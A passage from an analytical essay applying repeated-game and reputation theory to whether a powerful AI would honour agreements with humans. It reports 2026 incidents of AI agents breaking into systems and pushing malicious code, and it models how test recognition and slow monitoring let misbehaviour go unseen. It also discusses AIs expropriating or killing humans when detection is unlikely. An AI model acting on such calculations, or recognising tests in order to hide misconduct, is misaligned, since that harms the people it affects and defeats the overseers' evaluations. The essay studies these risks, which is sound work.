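Patience makes slow monitoring more effective. At δ = 0.99, humans could take 68 rounds to respond to a breach worth 5. But a round may be very short for an AI. If a system has a discount factor of 0.9 per task and finishes a task every minute, humans have six minutes to respond.

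Neither condition covers a breach that ends the game. Suppose a takeover attempt fails if humans notice the preparations in time to stop it, and succeeds otherwise. In the earlier takeover example, cooperation is worth 3 a round and failure is worth nothing. To deter an attempt, humans would have to be able to catch at least 40 percent of attempts in time if victory were worth 5 a round, and 99.7 percent if it were worth 1,000.

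### False alarms

A monitor that catches more breaches usually raises more false alarms too. In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in cartels. Each firm in their model has agreed to limit its output, but sees only the market price. A low price could mean that another firm has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms respond to any sufficiently low price with a price war of fixed length, then go back to the agreement.

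In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war punishes innocent firms, and the firms know it. They still have to start a price war when prices fall, because otherwise each firm could cheat and blame a weak market.

Suppose humans and an AI can both see an alarm that rings in 5 percent of rounds when both sides cooperate and in 50 percent when one side breaches. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, breaches would be deterred if both sides defected forever after the first alarm, but the average payoff would fall from 3 to about 2.4. Defecting for four rounds and then cooperating again would also deter breaches, with an average payoff of about 2.7, while three rounds would not quite be enough.

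Some of this loss is unavoidable. Let a be the chance of an alarm when both sides cooperate, b the chance after a breach, and L the present value of what each side loses once punishment begins. A breach raises the expected punishment by δ(b − a)L, and this must be at least T − R. Two innocent sides lose an average of δaL a round, which is therefore at least

a(T − R)/(b − a).

In the example, this minimum loss is 0.22 points a round. If a breach yields 20, it rises to 1.89, nearly all of the 2 points that cooperation adds over mutual defection. A more accurate alarm reduces the minimum, but more patience doesn't, as long as both sides suffer equally and respond to each alarm as it comes.

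### Public and private signals

The loss arises because the punishment that follows an alarm hurts both sides. If the alarm also pointed to a likely culprit, that side could compensate the other instead. In the example, a fine of about 4.9, due in the round after an alarm, would deter the AI. An innocent AI would still pay about 0.25 a round on average, but humans would receive the money, so the fine would not reduce the two sides' combined payoff.

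Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin generalised this idea in 1994. Their folk theorem covers players who all see the same noisy signals. It requires the signals to carry two kinds of statistical information:

- Any breach by a player must change the probabilities of the signals in a way that the player could not disguise by mixing other actions.
- For any two players, a breach by one must affect the signals differently from a breach by the other, so that evidence collected over time shows whom to punish.

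If the signals meet these conditions and one player's payoff can change while the others' stay fixed, sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to any feasible payoffs above their minmax levels.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when each side sees signals the other can't. If only humans saw the alarm, they could collect the fine whenever they liked by saying it had rung. If the punishment were mutual defection instead, they would be tempted to ignore the alarm, because they would know that an AI following the plan had not cheated and would not want to start a damaging fight. An AI that expected this could cheat. If humans did punish an innocent AI, it might mistake the punishment for an unprovoked breach and retaliate. Sugaya proved a folk theorem for private signals in 2022, but the strategies are far more intricate than a trigger strategy, and humans and an AI would still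 need a way to settle on one.

Players can also wait for evidence to build up before they punish. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) proves a folk theorem for players who continuously run a statistical test on each other's conduct and punish only when a player fails it. The proof must control both false alarms and missed breaches, and does so with e-processes, running scores that a player can check at any time without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

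Suppose an honest AI's work fails a random check 10 percent of the time by accident, and a cheating AI's work fails 20 percent of the time. Humans start with a score of 1, double it after each failure and multiply it by 8/9 after each pass. If the AI is honest, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 percent. If the AI cheats in every round, the score takes a little over 100 rounds on average to reach 100. This protects an honest AI, but only an AI with a discount factor above about 0.993 would care about a punishment so far away.

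### What each side can see

Developers can examine an AI far more closely than human negotiators, or the players in the standard theory, can examine each other. They can read its written reasoning, save its state just before a decision, and run thousands of copies from that point with small changes to what each one knows. They can also test it with false opportunities to cheat.

The AI may have advantages of its own. It can act faster than people can check, and it may have read the research on how developers monitor models. It may also recognise tests. Suppose half of an AI's tempting opportunities are tests, in which humans notice every breach, and half are real, in which they notice none. If the AI can't tell them apart, a breach has a 50 percent chance of being caught. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, then out of 100 opportunities it will identify 45 as tests. Only 5 of the other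 55 are tests, so a breach in one of those 55 has about a 9 percent chance of being caught, which is too low to deter the AI in the first example.

Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that seeing enough of a machine's strategy can make up for being less capable. Ismail calls a program superhuman if it outscores a representative human in at least one game, is never outscored in any, and never plays in a way that experts would judge below average. No such program can exist if three assumptions hold:

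- Access: the human can read and copy the program's strategy at any time, but can't change it.
- Rationality: the human plays the best response to that strategy.
- Freedom of the mind: the program can't copy the human's brain or otherwise predict what the human will do.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue while the total payoff grows. Suppose there are ten turns, whoever stops at turn n gets n + 1 while the other player gets n − 1, and the player at turn ten has to stop. As in a repeated game with a known last round, each player does better by stopping just before the other would, so the first player should stop immediately and collect 2. But in experiments with long centipede games, people overwhelmingly continue at first, and earn more. A program that usually stopped at once would therefore play below average. A program that continued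 would lose to a human who had read its strategy. If it planned to stop at turn 8, the human would stop at turn 7 and get 8, leaving the program with 6.

The result depends on all three assumptions. Without access, the human has to guess the program's strategy and may guess wrong. A human who isn't rational may waste the information, and a program that can predict the human may outguess them. Ismail therefore recommends making AI research widely accessible and strictly regulating digital copies of human brains.

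Access is the hardest of these assumptions to satisfy. To play a best response, a human would have to know what the system will do in a new situation, and a copy of its code doesn't reveal that. The definition of superhuman is also so strict that a program that lost one centipede game would not qualify, even though it might still be able to win a war. But the theorem identifies an advantage that humans could keep for some time if interpretability research makes models readable before models learn to predict people.

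### Observing an AI through its clients

Humans may also have to judge an AI by the behaviour of the people and programs it advises. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, prove a folk theorem for this situation. In their setting, several language models each advise a large population of clients, who play many copies of the same game against each other. Each model tries to maximise its own clients' total payoff. After each round, it sees what the clients did, but not which model advised whom.

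The main difficulty is working out which model is responsible for a breach. In one of the paper's examples, investigators question a planner, a burglar and a driver about a heist, and each names one of the others. If each is named once, all three go free. If two name the third, the third pays a fine and the other two get a reward. Three models advise the suspects in many such cases. Each model advises 80 percent of the clients in one role and 10 percent of those in each of the other two. The models have agreed that burglars will name drivers, but 1 percent of burglars name planners instead. Any of the three models could have caused this, because each advises at least 10 percent of the burglars.

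The proof solves the problem by reviewing one model at a time. At random moments, the model under review makes a test move, for example by telling all its burglars to name the planner. If it advises 10 percent of burglars, it can change at most 10 percent of all burglars' answers. If another model is cheating, one of its breaches will eventually coincide with a test that pushes the same way, and more than 10 percent of the answers will change. This clears the model under review, and the next model is reviewed. If the answers depart from the plan more often than the tests would cause, but never by more than the model under review could cause, the other models punish it for a fixed number of rounds.

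With this method, sufficiently patient models can approximately sustain any feasible payoffs above their minmax levels. Each might still gain by cheating, but the gain can be made as small as one likes. The result assumes that everyone knows what share of clients each model advises, that clients follow the advice, and that the game stays the same. Shaki and colleagues defend the second assumption as a reasonable approximation, since people often follow AI advice even against their own judgment. They leave changing games to future work.

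The result is encouraging for cooperation among AI systems with similar powers, because it shows that a cheat can be caught even when others observe its actions only indirectly. It is less relevant to humans and a much stronger AI, because the method needs many rounds of evidence to identify the cheat.

### How quickly people noticed in 2026

In 2026, AI agents did things that their developers and testers had not authorised, and people took anywhere from minutes to months to notice.

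The fastest detection came from live monitoring. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after the alarm. Rein, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, writes that current models are still fairly bad at concealing misbehaviour and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. He warns that this evidence is only as reliable as the systems that record it.

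Detection took longer at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, during a test of models' hacking abilities, and contained the incident within about an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to the technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

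A breach of Australian government systems went unnoticed for about eight weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI model gets into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident |
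| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency tells Australia's signals intelligence service |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

The model had reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

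If each round in the earlier calculation lasted a week, a delay of eight weeks would be too long to deter an AI with a discount factor of 0.9. The injured party had to wait another four weeks to learn of the breach, and it depended on the developer to tell it. A government that knows only what an AI company reports has a lower q than the company.

The longest delay was at Anthropic, which did not find a January breach until August. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which the company's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, and the January case was later found among them, bringing the total to four. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for its model Claude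 to review, and the review found no further cases as serious as those four.

As this search shows, the main strength of human monitoring is that people can re-examine logs with better tools. Only about one in two million flagged transcripts contained one of the four incidents, so the first pass was useful for deciding where to look but would have been a terrible basis for punishment. Humans also needed an AI to read the flagged transcripts, so their view of one model's conduct depended partly on another model's honesty.

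Outside reviewers see less than the AI company they review. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

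### Models that recognise tests

Tests are developers' best way to observe breaches that would be dangerous in the real world, but the results are hard to interpret if models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study conducted after the July incident, tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Anthropic's later models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in between 0 and 1 percent.

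The later models might be better behaved, or they might be better at spotting tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment. Their caution is reasonable, because if a model attacked in 60 percent of the tests it failed to recognise and in none of the others, recognising 98 percent of tests would lower its measured attack rate to about 1 percent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause of the improvement.

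A test could also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack in the belief that nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it received were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated in July, when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

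Asking a model about its conduct cannot reliably replace watching it. The researchers recreated the July incident in a simulation and gave copies of Mythos 5 more and more evidence that their target was a real person. When asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would do real harm. But copies that had the same evidence and carried on with the task attacked in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, 3 of 25 copies still did. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm real people.

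An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), was more reassuring. It tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. But UK AISI acknowledges that the tests might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success, which is how a patient AI waiting for better odds would behave.

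None of this shows that the models were calculating whether they would be caught. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably biased towards finishing its task, and that this led it to accept poor reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The reasons models gave for holding back from an attack were either that it would be harmful or outside the task, or that practical obstacles stood in the way. Neither is a fear of later punishment, the motive that the repeated-game argument relies on.

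## Treating humans well to keep the trust of other powerful agents

Even if humans couldn't detect or punish an AI's breaches, other powerful agents might. An AI might buy processors from other AI systems, rely on them for electricity or fear them as rivals. If they saw it rob people, they might stop trusting it, and it could lose more from the end of their cooperation than it gained from the theft. This argument holds even if humans have no power, provided that other agents would think worse of an AI for mistreating humans and would act on that opinion.

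### How conduct becomes a reputation

Economists treat a player's reputation as what others believe about its type, meaning the goals or habits that only the player knows. The classic example is Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, in which a monopolist faces a series of firms that could enter its market. A firm that stays out gets 0, and one that enters gets 1/2 if the monopolist gives way and −1/2 if the monopolist fights. The monopolist does best when firms stay out, gets 0 by giving way and loses 1 by fighting. It has no reason to fight the last firm, since there are no later firms to deter. The last firm will therefore enter whatever happened before, so the monopolist has no reason to fight the second-to-last firm either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

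Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that this result fails if the firms are even slightly unsure of the monopolist's motives. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. An ordinary monopolist would then fight early entrants to make later firms think it enjoys fighting. The firms expect this, so the first seventeen of twenty stay out.

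The eighteenth firm enters, because an ordinary monopolist now has few firms left to deter and fights with a probability of only 1/3. The total chance of a fight is 40 percent, with 10 points coming from the type that enjoys fighting and 30 from the ordinary type. After a fight, later firms therefore put the chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting at 10/40, or 25 percent. If it gives way, they put the chance at zero.

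A player can build a reputation for keeping its word in the same way. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) consider the strategy a long-lived player would most like to commit to. If the other players see any chance that it is a type that always follows this strategy, and it is patient enough, it gets nearly as much as it would from a real commitment.

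Suppose an AI plays the Work/Trade game with a different person in each round, everyone can see its record, and people think there is a 1 percent chance that it always trades. Each person works if they expect it to trade with a probability of at least 1/3. Whenever they expect less and it trades anyway, the chance that it always trades more than triples. Four such rounds raise that chance from 1 percent to over 80 percent, so at most four people withhold their work. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the AI can therefore guarantee itself an average of about 2.88 a round by always trading, close to the 3 it gets from equal trade. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, whereas the folk theorems for two patient players also allow equilibria in which the AI gets little more than 1.

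The AI may never build a reputation if people can refuse to deal with it before it has acted. A reputation also does not have to be for good conduct. Kreps and Wilson's monopolist profits from seeming vicious, and an AI that wanted its rivals to back down might likewise gain by crushing human resistance in public.

### Punishment by third parties

An observer unharmed by a breach still needs a reason to punish it. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), by the economist Michihiro Kandori, proves a folk theorem for communities whose members carry labels, such as a reputation or a licence. The community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if it updates these labels systematically.

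For example, suppose strangers meet in pairs to play the usual prisoner's dilemma. Members in good standing cooperate with each other. Anyone who cheats gets a bad label, and can remove it only by cooperating in the next round while the new partner defects. Cheating gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in the next round, which is worth 2.7 today with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, so nobody cheats. The partner who punishes the cheater gets 5 instead of 3, and so is willing to do it.

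This would protect humans only if robbing them led to a bad label. A community of AI systems might update its labels only when one AI cheated another. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) describes evidence that people enforce norms more easily within groups than between them. Schools in more ethnically diverse parts of western Kenya had less money, and their committees put less pressure on parents who were behind with fees. In an experiment in Uganda, people were more generous to their own ethnic group only when the recipient could tell who they were, apparently because members of their own group could punish them. AI systems that dealt mostly with each other might behave similarly towards humans.

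Intermediaries can help to a limited extent. Wolitzky discusses a model of borrowing in two shantytowns in Lima, in which a mutual friend vouches for the borrower. If the borrower doesn't repay, the friend's relationships with the borrower and the lender both end. The borrower can therefore credibly promise only as much as the weaker relationship is worth. Suppose a powerful AI's relationship with a second AI is worth 50, and the second AI's relationship with humans is worth 2. If the second AI vouched for the first, the first could credibly promise humans only about 2.

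A community without labels can rely on what Acemoglu and Wolitzky call contagion strategies in *Sustaining Cooperation*. A member who is cheated stops cooperating with everyone, their partners do the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the cheat. But a single member who cheats regardless of the consequences could destroy cooperation for everyone. Wolitzky argues that a community that might include a few such members needs to punish individuals, which takes a great deal of information and communication.

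Online marketplaces show how individuals can avoid punishment. An eBay seller with bad ratings can rejoin under a new name, so punishment can never leave a seller worse off than a newcomer. Markets can respond by giving newcomers poor terms until they have earned trust. An AI that could run copies of itself under other names would pose the same problem. Victims may also be afraid to complain. In 2006 and 2007, eBay sellers often retaliated against buyers who gave them bad ratings by rating those buyers badly, and in 2008 the company stopped letting sellers rate buyers. People who depended on an AI for food or medicine might have more to fear from reporting it than those buyers did.

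### Why merchants needed guilds

Medieval merchants often traded in foreign cities where rulers could seize their goods, and they usually could not fight back. A merchant could refuse to return, and the ruler would lose the tax on later visits. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a chapter by the economic historian Avner Greif, explains why this threat was too weak once trade had grown.

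Suppose twenty merchants bring a ruler 40 a year in tax. If one stayed away, the others would take over most of that merchant's trade, and the ruler would lose only 1 a year. At δ = 0.9 this loss is worth 9 today, so the ruler gains by seizing one merchant's goods, worth 10. If all twenty stayed away, the loss would be worth 360, more than the 200 the ruler could get by robbing them all.

A joint boycott is hard to keep up, because the ruler becomes more trustworthy towards anyone who breaks it. If only one merchant still came, that merchant might bring in 5 a year in tax, which would be worth 45 to the ruler over time. The ruler would then have good reason not to seize the merchant's goods, worth 10. Each merchant can see this and is tempted to resume trading.

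Merchants had to be well organised for a boycott to protect them, as the history of Bruges shows. In 1280 German merchants whom the city had mistreated moved their trade to Aardenburg, together with most of the other foreign merchants. Bruges signed a new agreement two years later. It then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on abusing the Germans, whose local association had no power over Germans outside the city.

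The German towns learned to enforce their boycotts in 1284, in a dispute with Norway. When Bremen refused to join, the others shut its merchants out of every German trading post abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges alone, and this time the city kept its agreement. During another boycott in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break ranks. The German league had threatened to exclude any disobedient town forever, and Cologne refused the offer. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

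Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) argue in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* that the guilds needed the power to restrict their membership but did not need to enforce boycotts among their own members. That would make joint action somewhat easier, though still only for members.

Like Bruges after 1282, an AI in the ruler's position could keep its agreements with better-organised partners while robbing less organised ones, in this case humans. To stop it, other AI systems would have to give up profitable trade to protect people, and refuse offers of a share in what it had taken. The merchants boycotted Bruges because any of them could be its next victim. AI systems would have the same motive only if they thought they could end up in the humans' place.

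### Property rights for AI systems

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems would have this motive if they owned property. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. The proposal would give AI systems with stable goals the right to earn wages, own assets and make contracts. An AI with savings would lose if property rights became less secure, so it would hesitate to seize anyone's property. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's proposal, this one doesn't assume that AI systems want human labour, and people could live entirely on income from land and shares.

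Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks other Americans hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly out of fear. If the states took everything from Alaskans, people elsewhere would wonder who was next and stop investing, which would leave even those whose property was safe with less to buy.

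Soviet Russia tried something close to this between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. Industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by about 40 percent, though the civil war caused some of the collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from the people who produced the goods. Taking it from people who produce nothing, which is the situation Assadi wants to cover, might do much less damage.

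In this account, secure property is a focal point, meaning that everyone respects it because they expect everyone else to. Assadi considers three alternative rules, which would reserve property for a single superintelligence, for agents with superhuman skill at coordination, or for AI systems in general. The argument holds only if switching to any of these rules would leave AI systems worse off. A single system that could do everything by itself would have no one to coordinate with, and Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain it. Assadi also warns that denying AI systems all rights would make humans and AIs the obvious sides in a conflict.

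### When humans are obsolete

Daniel Filan raised several objections with Assadi in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. One is that property rights are useful because they encourage work and investment. If humans no longer did any useful work, AI systems could limit property rights to agents that produce something, which would exclude humans but still protect working AI systems.

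Assadi replies that better systems will replace today's productive ones, which will then be living on their savings, just as humans are. A rule that takes property from the unproductive would therefore be bad for anyone who expects to become unproductive.

How strongly this motivates an AI depends on its patience. Suppose robbing humans would gain it 5 now, but would make it 20 percentage points more likely to lose property worth 100 when it became obsolete fifty rounds later. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, the expected loss is equivalent to about 12 today, so the AI holds back. It robs them if δ = 0.9, because the loss is then equivalent to only about 0.1. An AI that didn't care what happened to its property after its replacement would have no reason to hold back.

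There might also be a top group of systems that never became obsolete. Assadi thinks weaker systems could restrain them by going on strike or demanding higher wages after a robbery. In Filan's example, the top systems do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do 40 percent. If total output is 100 and human property yields 5 of it, the top systems would lose money by seizing that property once fear led the weaker systems to cut their output by more than an eighth, assuming the top systems bore the whole loss. If they bore only half of it, the cut would have to exceed a quarter.

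Filan points out that the top systems could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same hardware. Assadi answers that the weaker systems might wreck their own computers first. Also, the economy may always need small, cheap models for simple work, and the top systems would then have to replace the ones they destroyed. Both replies are plausible, but they depend on guesses about how easily an AI could sabotage its hardware and which models a future economy would use.

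### Ants, pigs and settlers

Humans don't respect the property of ants, and AI systems might surpass humans in their ability to coordinate by as much as humans surpass ants. Assadi, drawing on the writer Katja Grace, answers that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. If they could, they might hire ants to clean the insides of pipes. Parties that differ greatly in sophistication often coexist when both can understand a deal. Amazon doesn't take the ice cream of a man selling it on a beach, even though he might never understand the contracts and software Amazon uses.

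Amazon, though, operates under courts and police that are stronger than it is. The example shows that sophisticated and simple agents can share a legal system, but it doesn't show what the sophisticated ones would do if they could change the law without resistance.

Filan's example of pigs tests the fear of being next more directly. Animals seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. People who expect AI systems to surpass humanity could worry about the example they are setting, but Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replies that animals don't respect such a norm themselves, and that most people have never thought about how a future AI might view their conduct, whereas the AIs in an AI economy would constantly have stronger successors in mind. Assadi also said the argument might be a reason to go back to being vegetarian.

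The history of conquest offers evidence for both sides. Assadi notes that conquerors often left much property in place. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, and the Mongols dropped a plan to turn China into pasture after an adviser suggested taxing it instead. The exception Assadi takes most seriously is Tasmania, where European settlers took everything and destroyed most of the native population in the nineteenth century. Assadi attributes this to the enormous gap in technology, the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with, and the fact that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan suggests that the gap between AI and humans could become just as large. Assadi agrees, but expects that humans and AI will have shared a property system for a long time by then.

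The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. They had adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, and had signed treaties with the United States, but under President Andrew Jackson the United States took their land. Assadi calls this unjust and also irrational, because it gave other tribes good reason not to trust American offers and made wars with them more costly. But by this account the other tribes learned to fear being next, while white landowners had little reason to think that their own farms were in danger.

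Even if expropriation is rarely worthwhile, it might start by accident. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of trying it, and that once one does, the others have less reason to hold back. With a hundred such systems, the chance that at least one tries is about 39 percent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but thinks AI systems might police each other. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from one system, or a tightly coordinated group, rapidly outgrowing the rest of the economy.

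### What a robbery tells an observer

An AI that robs humans loses a partner's trust only if the partner takes the robbery as a sign of how the AI would treat it. Suppose an AI could be one of three types:

- faithful to everyone
- faithful only to the strong
- faithless

An observer that expects to stay strong can rely on either of the two faithful types. Suppose it initially gives a probability of 0.1 to the type that is faithful to everyone, 0.8 to the other faithful type, and 0.1 to the faithless type. Its trust, meaning its estimate of the chance that the AI will keep faith with it, is therefore 0.9. Then it sees the AI rob humans, which the first type would never do. If both other types would certainly have done it, the observer's trust falls only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89, so it has learned almost nothing about its own safety from the robbery.

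With initial probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, trust falls from 0.6 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. AIs faithful only to the strong are now rare, so an AI that commits a robbery is probably faithless.

An observer that expects to become weak will trust only an AI that is faithful to everyone, because it can't rely on one that is faithful only to the strong. If an AI robs anyone, the observer knows that the AI isn't faithful to everyone and won't trust it.

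| Initial probabilities (faithful to everyone, only to the strong, faithless) | Trust of an observer that expects to stay strong | Trust of an observer that expects to become weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | falls from 0.90 to 0.89 | falls from 0.10 to 0 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | falls from 0.60 to 0.20 | falls from 0.50 to 0 |

Suppose observers deal with an AI only if their trust is at least 1/3, as in the Work/Trade game. With the probabilities in the top row, the AI loses no partners after the robbery, because the strong observer keeps dealing with it and the one that expects to become weak wasn't dealing with it before. With the probabilities in the bottom row, it loses both partners.

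Assadi's fear of being next therefore deters an AI only if other agents thought it might be faithful to everyone. In this example, a robbery can lower their trust by at most the probability they first gave to the AI being faithful to everyone. Reputation protects humans best if many AI systems are already known to treat the weak well, because a selfish AI then has something to gain by imitating them. If nearly everyone already assumes that AI systems respect only strength, an AI that robs humans loses little trust.

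The result also depends on how AI systems usually treat humans. Suppose the probabilities are still 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, but only one in twenty of the AIs that are faithful only to the strong would rob humans, while faithless ones always would. A robbery then lowers a strong observer's trust to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.1), or about 0.29, which is too low for the observer to keep dealing with the robber. Either pattern can sustain itself. If AIs that are faithful only to the strong generally rob humans, they lose no partners by doing so. If they generally hold back, the few that rob humans look faithless and lose their partners, so the rest keep holding back.

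A norm against robbing humans could therefore survive among AI systems that didn't care about people, if it was in place early and observers could see clearly who had broken it. But a robber could still reinterpret the norm by saying that humans had attacked first, or that they were a special case because they were obsolete. Observers who believed this would learn little from the robbery about how the robber would treat them.

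### Observers an AI cannot see

An AI that had defeated every rival on Earth might still wonder whether other powerful beings were watching it. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence over the cosmos as a whole. These might be advanced alien civilisations, superintelligences, gods, or simulators running our world on a computer. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be vast or infinite and partly because of the simulation argument. That argument holds that if advanced civilisations run huge numbers of simulations of people like us, most people with our experiences live in simulations.

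Bostrom suggests that the host may have norms, much as countries and clubs do, and might treat newcomers according to how well they follow them. A superintelligence would then have a selfish reason to be modest and cooperative. He is mainly concerned with what kind of AI humans should build, and he doesn't claim that the host would want that AI to put humans first. He warns that focusing only on the welfare of humans and other life on Earth might be objectionable. The host's norms could also give more weight to powerful civilisations than to weak ones.

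A more specific argument is that an AI has reason to spare humans because it might be in a simulation. An AI that was about to kill everyone could not be certain that its world was real, and if it was being tested, the simulators might switch it off for failing. The AI would give up so little by leaving people Earth's tiny share of the Sun's light that even a one-in-a-billion chance of being in a test would be reason enough to spare them, if failing meant losing everything.

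However, simulators might instead be looking for an AI that wasted nothing, and switch off any that left sunlight to people. If the AI thought there was a one in a million chance that simulators would punish it for killing people, and a two in a million chance that they would punish it for sparing them, it would do better to kill them. Because sparing people would take so few resources, the AI's choice would depend almost entirely on which kind of simulator is more likely, and it would have very little evidence about that.

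Assadi raised a similar objection in the AXRP interview, about cooperation between distant civilisations that can't communicate and have to guess what each other wants. Assadi argued that reasoning about unknown beings gives no guidance, because one can invent a being with any preferences at all. Filan replied that the possibilities are not equally likely. Other civilisations probably evolved too, which tells us something about them, and beings that wanted to disrupt cooperation would gain little from it and so would be less likely to evolve. Assadi answered that the problem arises even if no beings want to disrupt cooperation, as long as some have goals that conflict with those of the beings one is trying to please.

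Filan's point gives an AI some reason to expect cooperative observers, since civilisations that last long enough to run simulations have presumably learned to live together. But they may cooperate with each other and still not care how an AI treats a weaker species, just as humans cooperate with each other and still kill pigs. Bostrom himself allows that members of the host might act at cross-purposes, and that simulators might have reasons not to intervene.

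Believing that its world is a simulation could also make an AI more dangerous, as when Mythos 5 attacked real people it had described as simulated. And an AI that spared people only because it might be in a simulated test could change its mind once it was confident that it wasn't. Bostrom notes that some selfish reasons for following the host's norms depend on uncertainty, which a better-informed civilisation might no longer have.

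## Experiments on people with unequal power to punish or leave

Economists and psychologists have tested much of this theory on people, usually students playing for small sums on computers. The experimenters decide who can punish, veto or leave, so they can change one side's power while keeping the rest of the game the same. The results show whether people cooperate when cooperation is possible in theory, and how they use an advantage over a partner they will meet again. They don't directly show how an AI would behave, because the subjects are all human and hardly any experiment lets one player eliminate another.

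### Equal partners

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled prisoner's dilemma data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects. In the repeated games, players knew the chance that another round would follow, which served as their discount factor. Each subject played a series of games and so gained experience.

Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a statistical model to the subjects' choices in the first round of a game. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the model implies these rates of cooperation:

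| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 24% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 43% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 58% | 63% | 75% |

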